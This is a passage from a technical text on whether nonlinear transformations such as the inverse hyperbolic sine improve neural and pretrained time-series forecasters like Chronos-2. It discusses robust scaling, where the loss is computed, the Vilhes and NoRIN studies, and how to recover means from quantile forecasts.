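Neural forecasting models need inputs on a common scale, but most only rescale them linearly. The evidence that a nonlinear transformation improves their forecasts is mixed. A pretrained model learns once from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further fitting, so its users get whatever transformation its developers chose. Amazon's Chronos-2, for example, applies an inverse hyperbolic sine to every series.

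### Standardising leaves skewness unchanged

The usual preprocessing is z = (y − a)/b, where a and b are the mean and standard deviation of the series' recent history. The network forecasts z, and back-transformation multiplies by b and adds a. Machine-learning researchers call this reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN. It lets one network handle both series with values of a few units and series with values in the millions. In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) found that a model trained on raw values gave the worst forecasts by every measure they used.

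A linear rescaling cannot change skewness, because it divides the average cubed deviation and the cubed standard deviation by the same factor. The values 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 have a skewness of 0.89 before and after standardising. Applying arsinh to the standardised values reduces it only to 0.75, whereas taking logarithms of the original values reduces it to zero. Arsinh is almost linear within about one standard deviation of the mean of standardised data, so it mainly protects against spikes and does not replace the logarithm for a series with steady percentage growth.

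A flexible network can also learn a curve of this kind from its training data, so it may not need one in advance. But unlike linear rescaling, a fixed transformation limits the influence of extreme values on training and changes which errors count most in the loss.

### From electricity prices to Chronos-2

Electricity-price forecasters were early users of the inverse hyperbolic sine with a location and a scale (Section 2). Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, follow a 2018 study by Uniejewski, Weron and Ziel and use

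w = arsinh((p − a)/b),

where p is the price, a is the median and b is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data. Grivas and colleagues applied the formula to hourly prices from six European areas between 2020 and 2025. It removed almost all the spikes and dampened the effect of the 2022 energy crisis. They treat the transformation as standard practice and do not test whether it improves the forecasts.

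The median and MAD are useful here because spikes distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose that 99 hourly prices have a mean of €50 and a standard deviation of €10, and that one more hour costs €1,050. The mean of all 100 prices is then €60 and their standard deviation is €100. The table shows how far the spike lies from the ordinary prices after each treatment:

| Treatment | Distance of the spike, in standard deviations of the ordinary prices |
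|---|---|
| Any linear rescaling | 100 |
| Mean and standard deviation, then arsinh | 31 |
| Median and MAD, then arsinh | 7 |

With the mean and standard deviation, the spike inflates b and squeezes the ordinary prices into a narrow band, where arsinh has little effect. The MAD, however, is zero when more than half the values are the same, as with a product that sells nothing on most days, and the formula then divides by zero.

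Chronos-2 uses the mean and standard deviation. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, describe four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the series' history.
2. Transform each value to w = arsinh((y − μ)/σ).
3. Forecast 21 quantiles of w for each future period, from 1% to 99%.
4. Back-transform each quantile with μ + σ × sinh(w).

*Chronos-2* uses arsinh to further stabilise the variance and reduce the influence of outliers on the training objective, citing precedents in econometrics and electricity-price forecasting. The first version of the model, *Chronos* (2024), used linear scaling. The revised *Chronos-2* paper (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four steps.

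Chronos-2's benchmark results do not show how much arsinh contributes to its accuracy. On 100 tasks in the benchmark fev-bench, Chronos-2 reduced quantile loss by an average of 47.3% compared with repeating the last seasonal cycle. TiRex, a pretrained model with linear normalisation, achieved 42.6%. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, and only Chronos-2 can use outside information such as promotions. The ablations in the 2025 report, which change one feature at a time, test a smaller model, training on synthetic data alone and training without very long histories, but do not test removing arsinh.

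### Which errors count most in training

The effect of arsinh on the loss depends on which loss the developers use. Suppose that the forecast equals the historical mean and the outcome lies some distance above it. The table gives the loss relative to that of a one-standard-deviation miss:

| Distance of the outcome, in standard deviations | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, standardised | 1 | 9 | 100 | 900 |
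| Squared error, after arsinh | 1 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| Absolute error, standardised | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Absolute error, after arsinh | 1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Under squared error, a single extreme value can dominate a training step, and arsinh largely prevents this. Many recent pretrained models, including Chronos-2, instead use quantile loss (the pinball loss from Section 7). Its slope does not depend on the size of the miss, so an outcome 30 standard deviations above the forecast pulls the forecast up no harder than an outcome 3 standard deviations above it. These models therefore need less protection from outliers in the loss, but extreme inputs can still disrupt them.

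With quantile loss, arsinh mainly changes how much errors at different levels count in training. Moving a forecast from the mean to one standard deviation above it changes w by 0.88, but moving it from 10 to 11 standard deviations above the mean changes w by only 0.09. The loss therefore depends roughly on the absolute size of errors near the mean and on the relative size of errors far from it. A network that could fit every case perfectly would forecast the same quantiles with or without arsinh, but real networks can't, and arsinh shifts their accuracy towards ordinary levels. That may not suit a planner whose costs come mostly from errors at peaks.

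The balance also depends on whether the developers compute the loss before or after back-transformation. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues analysed this choice for linear scaling in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). If training compares forecasts with outcomes in the original units, each series' effect on the network is multiplied by its scale, b, for absolute or quantile loss and by b² for squared error. A series measured in cents then has 100 times the influence of the same series in dollars, or 10,000 times with squared error. In an experiment with three sine waves whose sizes differed by up to a factor of 10, the network learned the largest about 50 times faster than the smallest.

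Stepka and colleagues then pretrained models with four architectures, using each version of the loss. Computing the loss on the scaled values lowered the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on one set of benchmarks and 21.9% on another. MASE divides each series' error by that of a simple forecast, so it gives small and large series similar weight. The scaled loss does the same, which gives it an advantage on this measure. A company that cares about total error in dollars might want large series to count for more.

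With arsinh, computing a quantile loss after back-transformation multiplies each observation's influence on training by √(b² + (ŷ − a)²), the slope of the inverse function at the forecast ŷ. Influence then grows with the series' scale b and with the forecast's distance from the series' centre a, which undoes the rebalancing described above. Chronos-2 avoids this by computing its loss on the transformed values.

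Likelihood-based training is an exception. If the transformation is fixed in advance, the network trains identically on either scale, because the two log-likelihoods differ only by the Jacobian term (Section 3), which does not depend on the network's weights.

### What other pretrained models do

Linear normalisation was still the dominant choice for large time-series models in 2026, according to Vilhes and colleagues. They distinguish three sources for the mean and standard deviation:

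- **The whole window.** TiRex uses this approach, and so does Chronos-2 before it applies arsinh.
- **An opening segment.** Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 use only the start of the window.
- **All data so far.** Toto and FlowState update the statistics as they move through the series.

Vilhes and colleagues and Stepka and colleagues both give Chronos-2 as their example of a model that adds arsinh. Stepka and colleagues surveyed 24 pretrained models, including several from 2026, but recorded where each computes its loss, not whether it uses a nonlinear function. Of the 21 models they could classify, 14, including TiRex-2, compute the loss after back-transformation, and 7, including Chronos-2 and Toto-2.0, compute it on scaled values. TimesFM-3 is among the three they could not classify. Developers have therefore not settled where to compute the loss even for linear scaling, which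 is the simpler case.

### A comparison with and without arsinh

Vilhes and colleagues ran the most direct test of arsinh in a large model. They trained a network with 300 million parameters to forecast each block of 32 observations from the preceding ones. They tried all three sources of the mean and standard deviation, each with and without arsinh, and kept the rest of the training setup the same. The opening segment was 256 observations long. They tested the models on about 115,000 signals, with histories of 128 to 512 observations and horizons of up to 512 steps.

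Arsinh helped when the statistics came from all data so far, and this combination gave the best results overall for histories longer than 128. When the statistics came from an opening segment, arsinh made the forecasts worse, and the results were consistently poor. Without arsinh, the opening-segment version ranked second overall and was best for short histories. Models with whole-window statistics generally fell in between, with or without arsinh.

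Scaling by the opening segment's mean and standard deviation fails with arsinh because a series can drift far from where it started. Suppose it settles 20 opening-segment standard deviations above the opening mean. A further rise of one standard deviation then changes w by only 0.05, which gives the network a very faint signal. When the forecast is converted back to the original scale, an error of 0.1 in w becomes an error of about two standard deviations. Vilhes and colleagues give a similar explanation. If the statistics keep updating, the centre and scale gradually follow the series, so after a lasting shift the values spend less time in the range that arsinh compresses heavily.

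The history lengths in the test support the idea that arsinh does its damage during training. When a history has 256 observations or fewer, the opening segment covers all of it, so the statistics describe the whole history when the forecast begins, yet arsinh still made the forecasts worse. The training windows were up to 1,024 observations long, so the data could drift far from the opening segment's statistics.

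The results also varied between datasets. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark separate from the training data, whole-window statistics gave the lowest absolute and squared errors for histories shorter than 1,024 observations. The models that used all data so far did very badly there on scaled error measures when they had 512 observations and forecast more than 288 steps ahead. This happened with and without arsinh, so the transformation was not the cause.

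Whole-window statistics also gave the lowest training loss but did not reliably give the best forecasts. During training, those statistics include values the network is supposed to predict, which is another case of the leakage described in Section 4.

Vilhes and colleagues define their loss on the original values, so their study does not test Chronos-2's exact method. Arsinh could have a different effect when the loss is defined on the transformed scale. The study also covers only one type of architecture.

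### Can a network learn the strength of the transformation?

Plain arsinh has a fixed shape, and a natural extension is to let the network adjust it. Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, tried this with Johnson's S_U transformation (Section 2):

w = γ + δ × arsinh((y − m)/s),

where m and s are the median and MAD of each input window. When they trained δ and γ along with the network's weights, δ drifted towards large values and γ towards zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data). They report that the models then behaved like ones with linear normalisation, although none of their tables shows these runs.

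Zhang and Xiao give two reasons for this "degeneration". First, the network can compensate for any increasing transformation of its inputs by adjusting its weights, so the loss hardly depends on δ and γ. Second, because they compute the loss in the original units, the scale of each window dominates the training signal. With little information about the best shape, training drifts towards whichever shape makes optimisation easiest.

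Their solution is to choose δ and γ outside the training loop:

1. Fit an S_U distribution to the training values by matching quantiles, which gives starting values.
2. Train the network with δ and γ fixed, and measure its squared error on validation data.
3. Use Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial in the light of earlier results, to search for better values over 60 trials.
4. Fix the best values and retrain the network with three random seeds.

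They tested six networks on exchange rates and four datasets from electricity transformers, at three horizons. NoRIN had a lower squared error than RevIN in 83 of the 90 comparisons, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Median reduction in squared error, 15 comparisons | Error on one dataset (ETTh1), 96 steps: RevIN | NoRIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 15% | 0.514 | 0.434 |
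| Informer | 12% | 0.494 | 0.431 |
| FEDformer | 11% | 0.509 | 0.447 |
| iTransformer | 2% | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| PatchTST | 1% | 0.394 | 0.390 |
| DLinear | 1% | 0.439 | 0.433 |

The networks that were least accurate to begin with gained the most. The choice of normalisation usually made little difference to PatchTST, the most accurate network in the table. The main exception was forecasting exchange rates 720 steps ahead, where NoRIN reduced the error of the last three networks by 18% to 25%.

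These gains probably do not come from adjusting the shape. With m and s fixed, δ only stretches the output of arsinh and γ only shifts it, so neither can change the skewness or tail weight of the network's inputs. (They do shape the distribution of y when w is standard normal, which is their role in Section 2.) A linear model with an intercept can produce the same forecasts for every choice of δ and γ. The best values may therefore be the ones that put the inputs on the scale that makes each network easiest to train.

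An ablation with Informer supports the same conclusion. Its squared error was 0.490 with δ = 1 and γ = 0, 0.447 with δ = 4 and γ = 0, and 0.430 with the optimised values of 3.96 and −0.64. Zhang and Xiao call the first setting equivalent to RevIN, but their formula reduces to plain arsinh there. If so, all three settings use the same nonlinear function, and the 12% improvement from the first to the third comes entirely from stretching and shifting it.

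NoRIN also differs from RevIN in using the median and MAD. A fairer test would use the same robust statistics for linear normalisation and tune its stretch and shift with the same 60-trial search.

### Quantile forecasts and mean forecasts

A network's quantile forecasts need no mean correction, because an increasing transformation preserves quantiles (Section 1). A network trained with squared error on the transformed scale still needs the correction to estimate the mean, as in More's study of Amazon's sales forecasts (Section 5). NoRIN computes its squared error on the original scale, so it needs no separate correction.

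A user who needs a mean from Chronos-2 should not use the 50% quantile, which is the median. The mean is the area under the quantile function, so a user can estimate it by back-transforming all 21 quantiles, joining them with straight lines and averaging over the probabilities. Averaging on the transformed scale first would bring back the bias. The table applies this method to the sales example, with a median of 100, and compares it with the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% that many other pretrained models provide:

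| Log-scale standard deviation | True mean | From 21 quantiles | From nine quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 113.3 | 113.4 | 109.0 |
| 1 | 164.9 | 164.1 | 139.2 |

(Beyond the outermost quantiles, the calculation holds the value constant.)

Nine quantiles miss much of the long upper tail, which contributes heavily to the mean. Even 21 quantiles leave gaps, so Chronos-2 uses linear interpolation to get the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles needed for a 95% interval. In the sales example, interpolating on the original scale would give an interval from 36 to 285 instead of the correct 37.5 to 266, even if the quantile forecasts were perfect. Chronos-2 still came first in 23 of 24 comparisons when Ansari and colleagues tested it against other models that forecast extreme quantiles, using two measures of interval quality for 90%, 95% and 98% intervals.

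A user who wants an interval around an annual total needs whole simulated paths (Section 5). The original Chronos generated such paths, but Chronos-2 gives separate quantiles for each month, so its users have to assume how errors in different months are related.
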